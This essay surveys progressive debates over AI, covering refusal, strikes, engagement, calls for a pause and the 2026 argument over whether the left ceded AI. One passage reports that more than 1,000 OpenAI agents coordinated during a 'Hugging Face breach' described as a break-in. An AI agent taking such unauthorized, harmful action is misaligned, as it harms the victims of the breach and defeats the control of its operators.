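Refusers can withhold money, as QuitGPT asks ChatGPT's users to do. At $20 a month, a million cancelled subscriptions would cost a company $240 million a year, which the largest companies could absorb for a long time. Meta spent $80 billion on its virtual world, the Metaverse, before giving up on it, according to Waging Nonviolence's *10 reasons to resist AI*, an explainer for left-wing organizers. But cancellations could do much more damage if they made investors doubt future demand, because companies are building data centers years before they expect to profit from them. Paris (2026), in *People Have the Right to Refuse AI*, made a similar argument about share prices, which she thinks depend on benefits that are always said to be coming soon.

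Withholding data is harder. Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, interviewed an artist who no longer posts work online and shows it only in person. Writers of fan fiction have put "do not scrape" requests at the top of their stories, and some have published sexual material to spoil the training data. Molly White, who writes a technology newsletter, doubts that stricter copyright licenses help, because the major AI companies have already trained models on works whose creators reserved all rights. Taking a gallery offline probably keeps new work away from scrapers, but it also prevents buyers from seeing the work online.

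Teachers can withhold their approval of AI, as a group of them did in July 2025 by publishing *An open letter from educators who refuse the call to adopt GenAI* (2025). GenAI is generative AI, which produces text and images. More than 1,000 educators signed, according to the careers site AcademicJobs. They object to exploited labor, pirated art and environmental damage, and they think the technology in its current form erodes students' ability to act for themselves. Furze (2025), in *The Right to Resist*, quotes several of their pledges. The signatories won't rewrite courses to insert AI in the name of "AI literacy", won't force colleagues to use it, and will respect students who refuse. He adds that this is not a call to ban AI. The letter may still make it harder for administrators to present a chatbot contract as the obvious future of education.

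Sometimes non-use alone seems to be enough to end an AI contract. Waging Nonviolence reports that Harvard cancelled its contract for ChatGPT after the university's senior adviser on AI said that undergraduates had adopted it far less than expected. But students who preferred another chatbot would have produced the same result, so the cancellation doesn't show that anyone refused on principle.

Public refusal can also weaken the belief that AI is inevitable. That belief is partly self-fulfilling, because people who expect everyone else to adopt AI will adopt it themselves to avoid falling behind. Someone who visibly gets by without AI is a small piece of evidence against it. Paris hopes that if enough people refuse, AI will not become ubiquitous. She calls refusal only a first step, and also wants cooperatives and workers' collectives to guide the technology.

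Other refusers want to protect standards of work. Sano-Franchini, Fernandes and McIntyre (2024), three professors of writing, published a guide with ten premises that presents refusal as a position for their whole discipline, not just a personal preference. Hult (2025), in *Refusing GenAI in Writing Studies*, circulated their definition, which covers deliberate refusal by individuals or groups "when and where we are able to do so". They have a decent argument that, if a writing class exists so that students learn to think by writing, an essay written by a chatbot teaches them nothing, however good it is.

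Unlike complaints about AI's mistakes, this argument still holds as AI improves. In *On Refusing AI*, the technology journalist Brian Merchant describes opponents moving towards this kind of argument. He says people used to argue about whether a particular product was good or bad, but now that they have seen what AI can do, they ask whether they want it in journalism or art at all. Paris still relies on the claim that AI works poorly, which is much weaker than it was in 2023.

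Merchant cites Wikipedia as an institution that refused AI. Its founder, Jimmy Wales, said in January 2026 that the site didn't ban AI. On 20 March, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the English edition's volunteer editors voted to ban using language models to generate or rewrite articles, with two exceptions, including one for basic copyedits to an editor's own writing. The editors control what goes into their 7.1 million articles, so they didn't need any company's consent. They still have to recognize AI text, and they can't control what companies do with the articles.

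### From refusal to bargaining

Merchant's best example of collective refusal is the strikes of 2023, when Hollywood's writers and actors refused to let studio bosses use chatbots to take over their work. The Writers Guild of America struck partly to limit AI in screenwriting. After months of negotiation, it won a contract that prohibited studios from using generative AI to replace human writers, according to Built In's *Anti-AI Explained*. Writers could use AI if the studio agreed, but the studio could not force them to.

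The writers got those terms by refusing to work, not by refusing to use AI. Studios could do without screenwriters using ChatGPT, but they had no ready substitute for a whole guild of screenwriters. The contract left the decision about AI partly with the writers and still allowed AI in the writing process. People who favor engagement could therefore also count the contract as a success, since the guild negotiated how its members and the studios would use the technology.

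A strike also solves a problem that individual refusers can't. One artist in the study by Taylor and colleagues worried that managers would cut a week's deadline to two days because the artist now had AI to help. An illustrator who turns down the shorter deadline may lose the job to one who accepts it, although both would prefer the week. AI developers face much the same problem when each fears that the others will race. A contract won by a strike binds all the writers, and studios that sign it can't simply hire whoever is most willing to accept worse terms.

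But this kind of bargaining power may not last, because it depends on employers needing the workers, and employers are buying AI partly so that they won't need them. In *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted*, Merchant told Hayes that bosses will use AI as leverage whether or not it can do the job, for example by warning staff not to ask for a raise. Workers who want limits on AI therefore have good reason to negotiate early. The writers' contract changed a decision in one industry, which is a real success at the third of the four levels, but the companies that build the models could carry on as before, without slowing down.

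### The case against a "shutdown" strategy

Gesturing Towards Decolonial Futures, a research and arts collective, argues from the left that refusal is a poor strategy. In Decolonial Futures' *To the Advocates of AI Shutdown*, the collective accepts that people have good reasons to fear AI, including ecological damage, surveillance and lost jobs. It then reconstructs how campaigners for a shutdown expect to win:

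1. They define AI narrowly and rigidly, and claim authority over what it is and what it can do.
2. They question the ethics of everyone who engages with AI, whatever their purpose or circumstances.
3. They use shame, blame and threats to people's reputations to discourage use and to recruit allies.
4. They assume that public abstention will spread until masses of people stop using AI, development halts, and institutions and governments feel enough moral pressure to regulate.

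The collective thinks shame backfires because it hardens people who already agree, emboldens AI's uncritical promoters and silences anyone who is unsure. People who fear public shaming may keep using AI, but they stop talking about it, so nobody can discuss the risks with them. Critics also overlook how marginalized people use AI, including uses that give them some relief from other burdens. The collective says moral pressure alone has never stopped a useful, widely adopted technology, citing cars and smartphones. It also suspects that some professionals who call AI unreliable are really defending their own status.

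A second objection is that individual users are not the main source of harm. The collective blames the conglomerates that own the computing infrastructure, the military partnerships that design autonomous systems, and an economy that treats personal data as a resource to mine. It expects that these systems would continue at the same pace even if campaigners shamed the public into giving up AI tomorrow, so asking people to abstain would only draw attention away from these systems.

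The collective also argues that AI is a symptom of exploitation that began long before it. It compares a shutdown to recycling or banning plastic, which it considers necessary but insufficient because they don't address the habits of consumption and denial behind the damage. It wants campaigners to say how they would deal with habits that would persist without AI.

The collective's last main objection is about power. Several members have lived in the Global South, where, they say, holding a moral position does not automatically give anyone influence over institutions. To them, shutdown campaigners seem to assume that a Western order that partly protected democracy and oversight still exists and still responds to moral arguments. The collective believes that this order is gone and that the new centers of technological power don't follow its moral standards.

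The collective still respects conscientious objectors. It accepts that principled refusal has sometimes exposed harm and disrupted institutions, and objects mainly when refusers try to coerce others through shame. In return, it asks refusers to respect people who engage with AI.

The collective is rather vague about its own plan, which is to redirect a fraction of the world's computing power toward changing the culture that makes AI harmful. In practice this means experimenting with AI tools that are supposed to help people handle complexity and feel more responsible to one another. It admits that it can't prove this reduces harm, any more than refusers can prove that abstention changes the balance of power. It speaks of a "tiny possibility" that AI could help in the transition it hopes for, and says it is willing to be wrong.

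### Does the critique describe real campaigns?

The collective names no campaign, and several well-known groups of refusers don't follow its four steps. In *Giving Voice to Generative AI Refusal in Rhetoric and Writing Studies*, Fernandes and McIntyre, two of the professors behind the writing guide, say they don't police AI in their own classrooms, though they don't want to teach with it either. The signatories of the educators' letter promised not to force colleagues to act against their ethics. Refusers can also be the targets of hostility. In an abstract for AAAL's *Invited Colloquium*, planned for a 2027 applied linguistics conference, all three professors behind the guide describe responses to the idea of refusal that range from relief to outright hostility.

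Some refusers do use shame, though. Waging Nonviolence recommends making AI "profoundly uncool" and approves of mocking its products. It gives the example of New Yorkers who defaced subway advertisements for an AI companion called Friend. They targeted a company, but people who want to make AI uncool are bound to embarrass some of its users. The pressure among artists is plainly personal. An illustrator surveyed for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) called being caught with AI art a professional "death sentence". Another artist, who doesn't use AI, records the creation of most pieces as proof against false accusations.

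It is unclear whether shame makes people hide their AI use rather than stop. Several artists in the study by Taylor and colleagues complained about people passing off AI images as their own work, as the collective would predict. But someone might hide AI use simply to charge more. Shame may also reduce use where a profession can enforce its norms, as when art directors blacklist offenders or conventions ban AI art. Surveys won't easily settle this, since people who hide their AI use from colleagues may also hide it from researchers.

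The critique applies much less to bans aimed at companies. A treaty that limits large training runs doesn't require any user to abstain, and a member of PauseAI could consistently use ChatGPT to draft a letter demanding one. The collective's point about corporate and military systems is a reason to prefer such campaigns. Waging Nonviolence reports that workers and activists forced Microsoft to void a contract with the Israeli military, and that 68 US cities rejected or cancelled license-plate cameras from Flock Safety. If those accounts are right, campaigners can interfere directly with the systems the collective worries about, without shaming ordinary users.

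The claim that AI is only a symptom has less force than the collective suggests. Many refusers already agree with it. In *Resisting AI*, a review of Dan McQuillan's book of the same name, Schneider credits McQuillan with drawing attention to drone-patrolled borders and corporate credit scores, where the enemy is an older structure of power that now uses AI. McQuillan still concludes that people should resist. A symptom can also be worth treating, as the collective accepts in the case of plastic. And the argument hardly applies to campaigners who fear extinction, because a superintelligence that escaped human control would be a new danger, one the collective doesn't discuss.

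Its argument about institutions is a more serious problem for campaigners who want a treaty. A city council can cancel a camera contract because its voters are angry, whatever the state of the liberal order. But a treaty on superintelligence depends on the US and Chinese governments, and moral pressure from foreign campaigners is unlikely to persuade either.

The collective is less convincing when it treats refusal as something people in the comfortable North do. Tech Policy Press' *The World Is Already Resisting AI* lists cases of resistance, and nearly six in ten of those tied to a region came from the Global Majority, roughly the world outside the rich Western countries. Plenty of people outside the North have therefore chosen to resist, although the list counts reclaiming and reimagining AI as well as refusing it. The list deliberately focuses on the Global Majority, so the figure can't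 show where resistance is most common.

Some evidence also supports the collective's doubts about moral pressure. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build*, reviewed about 160 sources on why organizations decide not to build AI systems or abandon ones they have started. They then examined actual cases, using a database of AI incidents and a survey of practitioners, and found that the reasons often had nothing to do with ethics. Projects can fail because they cost too much, the data are poor or managers lose interest. But the reasons also include resistance from employees and activists, customers who don't want the product, and low adoption in trials. Refusers can cause some of these, and a manager who cancels a system because nobody uses it doesn't have to share the users' objections.

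### What engagement involves

In *Abstinence From AI Is Not the Answer* (Undark, 2026), Cristopher Moore, who studies AI in criminal justice, and the biologist C. Brandon Ogbunu say they want people affected by AI to gain knowledge of it and control over it. They sympathize with people who refuse AI, such as Jim Lee, the president of DC Comics, who promised that the company will never support AI-generated stories or art while he and a colleague are in charge. They also sympathize with the movement that calls itself Luddite, which they consider more pro-human than anti-technology. But they object to an extreme wing that thinks people can prevent AI's harms simply by not using it, and they compare this view to abstinence-only sex education and zero-Covid policies.

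Moore and Ogbunu give two main reasons for engaging with AI rather than refusing it. One is that billions of people will use AI anyway, because it is available and makes their lives easier or more entertaining. The other is inequality. Privileged students already use AI to write college essays and learn languages, so telling poorer communities to abstain would deny them the same help and leave them easier to manipulate. Moore and Ogbunu want a workforce of public-sector experts who don't depend on corporate profits. These experts would test systems for accuracy and fairness, explain them to the public, and work with communities on rules for when and whether to use them.

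Moore and Ogbunu expect critics to call this tedious bothsidesism, or to call them wimps who have given in to the status quo. They answer that nothing is easier than demanding that the world get rid of whatever troubles us. That is unfair to strikers, who went months without pay, and to artists who turn down work. They also tend to treat refusing AI as ignoring it. A person can understand how a chatbot works without paying for one, just as a doctor can understand cigarettes without smoking. Moore and Ogbunu do have a real disagreement with educators who reject "AI literacy" as a reason to add AI to their courses, since a student who never hears about AI in class will learn about it from companies or friends.

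Besides public expertise, engagement can mean reducing harm from AI that people will use anyway. Waging Nonviolence would prefer that AI companions didn't exist, but it supports laws like California's, which requires companies that run companion chatbots to verify users' ages and publish their procedures on self-harm. Many people can evidently support both harm reduction and abolition, on different timescales.

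Worker bargaining has produced the clearest result so far, the Hollywood contract. Public or cooperative ownership would go further. Moore and Ogbunu call for ownership and control, and Paris points to the People's AI Action Plan as one model for giving workers a say. But neither essay explains how the public would acquire a laboratory or the data centers it needs. Moore and Ogbunu's actual proposals are about expertise and regulation, which could make companies more accountable while leaving them in private hands.

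Some critics work with developers, or with the organizations that buy their products, on technical changes or policy. This gives them a chance to fix faults that outsiders can't see, but they risk depending on a company for access. The company can also take their advice on small matters while ignoring it on large ones. In writing studies, Writing Commons' *Why Writing Studies Should Lead—Not Resist—the GenAI Revolution* recommends a kind of engagement that doesn't need this access. The professors who wrote it accept many of the refusers' worries, but want teachers to show students how to use AI critically because it is already part of how people communicate and work.

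Engagement doesn't have a clearly better record than refusal. Moore and Ogbunu rely mostly on analogies and give no example of public experts who changed how a company or government used AI. The collective admits that its approach is unproven. Refusers can cite the Wikipedia ban as a success, and both camps can claim the writers' contract. In each case, people used the control they had over a workplace or a publication. Neither case shows that refusal or engagement can slow the development of more capable models.

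### Who can afford to refuse

Jiang, Taylor and Agnew surveyed 378 professional visual artists, a group whose livelihoods AI threatens, between October 2025 and January 2026. Of those who answered a question about their income, three quarters lived mainly from their art. About 85% of the artists never used generative AI in their work, and 99% disliked it. The researchers recruited largely through their own contacts and social media, and told people that the survey was about AI's impact on the workplace, which probably attracted opponents of AI. The results therefore don't show how common refusal is among artists generally.

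The responses are more useful on how refusing AI affects artists professionally. About a third of respondents said that their bosses or clients encouraged AI use, and another third said that they discouraged it. Those whose bosses or clients discouraged it were mostly freelancers or dealt directly with clients, and for some of them refusal was good for business. One illustrator had a "somewhat curated clientele" who came partly because the illustrator didn't use AI. Artists in formal jobs more often faced pressure to use it. One had heard from a former boss that employees who wanted a future in the company needed to embrace AI.

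Refusing AI also gave these artists little protection from it. About 80% believed they were competing with AI, and 90% said it had reduced their opportunities for income. That makes sense, because clients can still use an image generator when an artist refuses to. It would help much more if the clients refused. Collective bargaining might also help, but only 43 respondents, or 12%, belonged to a labor organization, although 38% worked in an industry that had one. Most of them are therefore in a much weaker position than Hollywood screenwriters were in 2023.

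Taylor and colleagues interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States between March and May 2024. Eight never used generative AI, six rarely did and one sometimes did. Many said they avoided it in solidarity with artists whose work companies had taken without consent. One had asked ChatGPT to explain a technical concept and felt guilty, as if she had betrayed her values. Only one of the 15 made a living mainly from art, so most could refuse AI without risking their main income. But they faced other drawbacks, such as giving up an online audience or having to prove that their work was real. The sample leaned toward critics of AI, even though the researchers had asked for both positive and negative views.

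Blind people looking for work have more to lose from refusing AI. For *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026), Imteyaz, Liang and colleagues interviewed 17 blind or low-vision job seekers, ten of them unemployed, in the summer of 2024. Several used AI to get past employers' AI. One pasted job descriptions into a word-cloud generator to see which terms appeared most often, and another asked ChatGPT which keywords it would look for. Some relied on AI to read screens that their usual software couldn't handle. One photographed their computer screen so that an app could describe where the cursor was.

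Others avoided AI, which Imteyaz and colleagues call "strategic refusal". One didn't use it to apply for jobs because they thought employers shouldn't use it to screen applicants, and they hoped to help set a standard. They feared that software would reject anyone who said they didn't drive, whereas a human might call them for an interview anyway. The researchers write that participants who avoided AI succeeded with traditional methods, but this seems to rest on one person, who got a job through informational interviews and had a relative's help with a résumé. The applicant who refused on principle had applied for more than 20 jobs in a year and was still unemployed. A third, who avoided AI mostly because he didn't find it helpful, was unemployed too. With so few people, we can't tell whether refusal hurt their chances, but the study doesn't show that it worked.

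Imteyaz and colleagues point out that sighted applicants who turn down AI tools can still fill in the forms. A blind applicant may be refusing a tool that never worked properly for them, or one they need to apply at all. Neither group can refuse the employer's software without giving up their chance at the job. This supports Moore and Ogbunu's worry about inequality, though the employers' own AI created part of the need for AI help.

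Institutions could make it easier to refuse AI. AcademicJobs reports that writing professors passed a resolution at their annual convention defending the right of teachers and students to make their own decisions about generative AI. The resolution also recommends AI-free versions of assignments, so that students who refuse can stay engaged in class. For hiring, Imteyaz and colleagues want systems to show applicants how the software has read their résumés before they submit them, and to give those who are rejected an easy way to reach a human reviewer. A blind applicant could then object to automated screening and still have a chance at the job.

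## How progressive critics respond to calls for a pause

People who refuse to use AI don't necessarily want a pause in its development. Some of the industry's best-known critics rejected the idea as soon as the Future of Life Institute proposed it in March 2023. The institute's open letter cited a 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots" because they string likely words together without reference to meaning. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, wanted a different kind of action.

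### The "Stochastic Parrots" reply

The four answered three days after the letter in a joint statement published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023). They thought FLI had exaggerated the technology's abilities by writing about "powerful digital minds" with "human-competitive intelligence". In their view, such language does harm because people who imagine a mind behind the text trust it too readily and, when something goes wrong, blame the machine instead of the company that built it.

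They also thought FLI was worried about the wrong risks. They blamed this on longtermism, a philosophy that gives great moral weight to the far future. They complained that the letter addressed none of the harms AI was already causing, including worker exploitation, data theft, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

Their other complaint was that the industry was deciding what the choices were. FLI had written that society would need to adapt to the disruption AI would cause. The four thought FLI was taking the companies' plans for granted and leaving everyone else to choose only how fast to carry them out. They agreed with FLI that "unelected tech leaders" shouldn't make such decisions, but didn't want academics who depend on Silicon Valley money to make them either. They wanted a say for the people AI affects most, such as immigrants facing automated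 border surveillance and artists whose work companies had taken.

Instead of a pause, the four asked for laws that would make companies label synthetic media, disclose their training data and model designs, and take responsibility for what their products do. A company could comply with all of this and keep training larger models, though disclosing its training data might slow it down a bit by exposing it to lawsuits over anything it had used without permission.

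Mitchell added, in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT-4", and that the letter's priorities suited FLI's supporters. Elon Musk, one of those supporters, signed the letter. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that his foundation gave FLI about €3.5 million in 2021 and was its largest listed donor.

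FLI's defenders can point to the text of the letter. The passages in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) include a question about automating away all the jobs, "including the fulfilling ones". FLI also wanted developers to be confident of a powerful system's benefits before building it, which puts the burden on companies, as the four wanted. The four welcomed the letter's proposal for watermarks to identify synthetic media, which were on their list of harms, so it is too strong to say the letter addressed no current harm. But the four were right that six months without larger models would have done little for an artist or a content moderator.

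The four gave no evidence for their charge of distraction, that attention to future harms takes attention away from present ones. FLI denied that anyone had to choose between the two, and some critics now take a milder position than critics did in 2023. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but think that extreme positions, both optimistic and pessimistic, hinder effective AI governance.

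The charge of hype has held up less well. Senator Bernie Sanders (2026), in *Pause AI Development NOW*, described how more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had sent each other tens of thousands of messages during the Hugging Face breach. Software that can organize a break-in is dangerous whether or not it has a mind. But the point about blame still holds, because OpenAI built those agents and set them their task, which is easy to forget when people call them "rogue".

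### Signatories who could have paused

Critics also complained that some of the people warning about AI had the power to pause and didn't. Musk, for example, signed the letter and launched his own AI company, xAI, in the same year. In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, Spinellis objected that the pause would mainly hold back OpenAI, which had the best model, and give other companies, including some that employed signatories, time to catch up.

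Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had much more power to pause, but neither signed FLI's letter. Two months later they signed a one-sentence statement that called for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" but didn't ask anyone to stop (Goudarzi, 2023). They therefore broke no promise by continuing, though people understandably doubted them. In Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research program on AI at Cambridge, explained that newcomers hear executives say their technology might destroy the world, then watch them build it. They conclude that the executives are either psychopaths or don't believe their own warnings.

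The letter's defenders can reasonably answer that most signatories, such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, didn't head a company with a giant training run to stop. They can also reply that a company that stops alone may fall behind, which is why FLI asked everyone to stop together.

But the second answer doesn't excuse doing nothing. Jack Phillips's *Call Me A Radical* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November 2026 that the company would delay pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) described this as halting development of Anthropic's most advanced models, which overstates it. Still, a leading company can evidently accept some delay without waiting for its rivals.

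Hypocrisy among supporters of a pause is a poor argument against it, but a good reason to care about who writes the rules. By September 2026 the heads of the largest laboratories were all endorsing some kind of slowdown, and critics again suspected self-interest. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, said that when powerful companies lock up a market, their rivals must sell or close. David Bellamy, whose research institute's model is about six months behind the leaders', said that a freeze would let whoever had the strongest model dominate.

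In 2023, critics had made the opposite objection, that a pause would help companies that were behind. Both objections can be right, because they apply to different kinds of pause. If governments cap models at the leaders' current level, a company six months behind can catch up in roughly six months. If they stop all training, it stays six months behind until the freeze ends. Anyone on the left who worries mainly about concentrated power should therefore prefer a cap, although more companies would be ready to race when the cap ended.

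Progressive politicians would rather take the decision away from executives. Shultz (2026), in *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren't Serious About Slowing Down*, dismissed the industry's calls two days before Amodei published an essay in favor of slower progress. After the essay, Alaska Native News' *Hit the Brakes* reported that progressives wanted Congress and regulators to lead. Representative Ro Khanna called for a ban on AI that improves itself, plus mandatory liability and criminal penalties. His liability proposal is close to what Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell wanted in 2023, though they didn't ask for a ban.

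### Which positions support a pause

Bender and Alex Hanna argue against AI hype in *The AI Con* (2025). They call artificial intelligence "a con" and predict that it will make people's jobs worse without replacing them. Cory Doctorow, a science fiction and technology writer, calls AI a "spicy autocomplete machine" and the investment in it a bubble.

People who believe this have little reason to campaign for a pause. If investors are about to lose interest, the largest training runs will end for lack of money, and a treaty on superintelligence would only promote a product that nobody can make. But they still think AI does harm. Doctorow, quoted in Transformer, says bosses are firing productive workers and replacing them with "janky AI", so the workers lose out even if the technology fails. Someone who agrees with him can consistently support strikes, lawsuits and local bans on data centers.

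Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) raise a related objection in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*. They argue that protesting against "AI" as a single agent reinforces corporate hype and power, because the term doesn't refer to any one coherent thing. This is a fair criticism of slogans, but it matters less for a treaty, since drafters have to say what they are limiting, as PauseAI does in its proposal.

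Sanders thinks AI is powerful enough to need stopping. In September, he and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently, pause advanced AI research until the United States had strict safety rules, and direct the government to seek treaties (Leigh Phillips, *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, 2026). In a Senate speech on 2 December, Sanders gave extinction as a reason, along with threats to jobs, privacy, children and democracy. Common Dreams reported that he compared AI with unsafe toys, which would cause an uproar if they injured children. He also asked why the public should trust the decency of the billionaires who own AI companies. So Sanders supports a pause partly out of the same distrust that led other critics to reject one.

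Organized labor has asked for something less drastic than a pause. According to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026), unions at a June 2026 convention passed a resolution telling politicians to choose between Big Tech's profits and "responsible and careful technological change". Workers who expect to bargain over AI don't need its development to stop, though a pause might help them keep their current bargaining power for longer.

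People who want public ownership of AI have a reason to oppose a permanent ban, since nobody can share the gains from an illegal technology. In *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), the British journalist Aaron Bastani imagined technology freeing people from toil, and he had earlier talked about a working week of 10 or 12 hours. That kind of automation may not require superintelligence, so banning only superintelligence could leave much of his vision intact. The journalist Chris Hedges, introducing an interview with the historian Jill Lepore titled *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, called the capitalists behind AI a greater risk than the technology. Lepore argued for public oversight. A pause could give governments time to set up public ownership or oversight, but it wouldn't by itself take anything away from the current owners.

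Some on the left see extinction risk and corporate power as a single problem. Phillips rejects the claim that warnings about extinction are "criti-hype", or criticism that helps to sell AI by exaggerating its power. An introductory caption in the original publication, Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), describes labor power and state regulation as a "pincer movement" against AI's dangers. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First makes a similar case in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. He considers problems such as lost jobs and surveillance to be symptoms of a deeper one, a set of unaccountable billionaire investors and executives. By this reasoning, companies gamble with human survival and take artists' work because both are profitable and nobody stops them.

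This position supports a pause if a government enforces it. It also suits people trying to build a coalition, but extinction risk and corporate power only partly overlap. A publicly owned laboratory could also lose control of a superintelligence, and governments have military reasons to race even without pressure from shareholders.

### The 2026 dispute over whether the left had ceded AI

Dan Kagan-Kans published his essay *The left is missing out on AI* in Transformer on 16 February 2026. He argued that left-wing magazines, including The Nation, The New Republic and n+1, had settled on the view that a chatbot merely predicts the next word. He traced this view to academics, above all Bender, who holds that a system trained only on text cannot in principle learn what words mean.

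Kagan-Kans considered that a philosophical position, which no improvement in AI could refute. He thought readers mistook it for a measurement of what AI can do, then waited for the bubble to burst and made no plans in case AI kept improving. He compared them with people who dismissed climate change because carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere. He believed that the right was taking both the dangers and the uses of AI more seriously, and that whoever reaches a big issue first gets to set the terms of the debate. He exempted Sanders and, to some extent, other politicians left of center from his criticism.

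Gita Jackson replied the same week in Aftermath with *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited*, pointing out that leftists like high-speed rail and mRNA vaccines. Jackson wrote that they judge a technology by whether it improves their lives and livelihoods, and that generative AI does not, except for people who stand to get rich from it. Jackson also disputed the technology's capabilities, arguing that simple math done billions of times is still simple math and that chatbots often can't count the Rs in "strawberry".

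Brian Merchant published a full reply the following week, *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate* (2026). He cared less about whether left-wing writers understood AI than whether they were persuading people. He cited polls in which Americans were more worried than enthusiastic, successful opposition to data centers, popular state laws, and public support for the actors and screenwriters who struck in 2023. Merchant credited much of this to left-liberal arguments about labor, energy and stolen work, though he acknowledged that AI executives had helped by announcing that they meant to automate everyone's job. He also suspected that people who accused the left of ignorance wanted to change the terms of the debate.

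Catherine Bracy's group, TechEquity, leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning organizations that campaigns for AI rules in California. In *The Critics are Right*, Bracy called Merchant's rebuttal persuasive but mostly sided with Kagan-Kans. She thought progressives owed much of their progress to how badly the industry behaves. She argued that whether AGI is close makes no political difference, because AI is already changing society and the left needs a program that accounts for it. She complained that progressives talk about "algorithmic bias" and "surveillance capitalism" while ordinary people worry about their children, their relationships and their dignity. She said the most compelling argument she had heard for regulating AI came from Steve Bannon, the right-wing populist and former Trump adviser.

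### Testing the claims

Kagan-Kans was right that many left-wing writers dismiss AI. Bracy wrote that anyone working on her side of AI policy has to admit that the sentiment is widespread, and Jackson repeated the view Kagan-Kans was criticizing. But Kagan-Kans chose his quotations, and they don't represent everyone. Merchant told the Carnegie Endowment that he would "definitely not go so far" as to call AI useless, and that it can write code. A historian who commented on Kagan-Kans's essay said humanities scholars worry less about whether chatbots work than about students using them before learning the basics.

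Later events have weakened the dismissive view. In autumn 2025, n+1 predicted that progress would stall after GPT-5. Kagan-Kans noted that three stronger models came out within weeks, and the Hugging Face breach followed the next July. By February 2026, the leading models had also mostly learned to pass Jackson's strawberry test. The bubble may still burst. Kagan-Kans accepted this but doubted that a crash would stop AI development, and campaigners would be unwise to rely on one.

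Merchant's claim about data centers looks stronger now than when he made it. Data Center Watch, a group cited by Brookings, counted 75 projects worth $130 billion that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026, about as many projects as in all of 2025. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that in the November midterms, voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centers.

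It is unclear how much credit the left can take for this. The American Prospect (2026) describes opposition to data centers as bipartisan and strongest where companies have already built them. In Virginia, the share of residents who would be comfortable with a new data center in their community fell from 69% in 2023 to 35% in 2026. People who live near a data center can come to oppose them without any help from progressive critics. But Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports a national poll in which only 8% of opponents knew of a data center near their home. Most opponents must be reacting to something else, possibly including arguments like Merchant's.

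The left has a better claim to credit in New York, the first state to impose a moratorium on data centers. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) attributes the moratorium to Governor Kathy Hochul working with Kristen Gonzalez, a progressive state senator. But Hochul ordered a one-year pause rather than the three years Gonzalez had wanted.

Kagan-Kans also thinks the left loses influence by dismissing AI. That seems mostly wrong for fights over workplaces and data centers. Screenwriters had good reason to restrict chatbots in 2023, even though chatbots were still bad at screenwriting, and a data center uses just as much electricity if its models are useless. But he seems to be right about a pause on frontier AI. People who think AI is only autocomplete won't spend years negotiating a treaty to contain it, so they will leave the treaty to others.

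Kagan-Kans was less convincing about the right. Some conservatives do campaign against AI, but NPR calls President Trump "the loudest voice" against a slowdown, while Sanders promises to reintroduce a bill for a pause. Believing that AI is powerful can just as easily make a politician want more of it. He also reports that 44% of Republican political consultants use AI daily for work, compared with 28% of Democratic ones, but this doesn't show that either party gains votes from using AI.

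Bracy's advice to talk about families and human dignity is plausible. Merchant's evidence doesn't contradict it, since a movement can win local fights and still lack a national message. But she supports it mainly with her own reaction to speakers who moved her. Voters might agree with the message and still vote on other issues, such as the price of groceries.

### What joint action requires

By the end of February, PauseAI and Pull the Plug were marching through London together, though they had settled none of these questions. Outside Google DeepMind's headquarters, PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the crowd that they didn't agree on everything but had "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down", Transformer reported. The organizers let speakers give their own reasons. PauseAI's leaders talked about extinction, while Rachael Kent, a lecturer who had won a class action against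 Apple over its App Store, talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Afterwards the marchers discussed their fears in small groups, and the organizers welcomed respectful disagreement.

This worked well enough for a march. Pull the Plug counted 500 people over the whole day, while a PauseAI protest the previous summer attracted a few dozen. Public worry about AI may explain some of the growth, but many who came because of data centers or stolen art probably wouldn't have turned out for a rally about extinction alone.

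Groups that want to do more than march together need to know one another, and often they don't. FLI organized the New Orleans meeting that produced the Pro-Human AI Declaration, and invited people from across what it called the "Bernie-to-Bannon" spectrum. Bracy had never met 97% of the people there, but they wrote the declaration together within two days. She also said that AI safety groups, which have more money than hers, seem to save their harshest criticism for progressives. Some of the hostility between the two sides may therefore come from lack of contact, which is much easier to fix than a difference in values.

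They also have to share control. McCoy argues that the people AI already hurts should be at the center of a movement because they will fight hardest. The safety side is far from doing this. Transformer described the crowd at Stop the AI Race's March 2026 protest in San Francisco as mostly men and nearly all white, although a 2025 report by Seismic found that women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men. If PauseAI invited content moderators or nurses to lead a campaign, it would have to accept that they might rank extinction well below other concerns.

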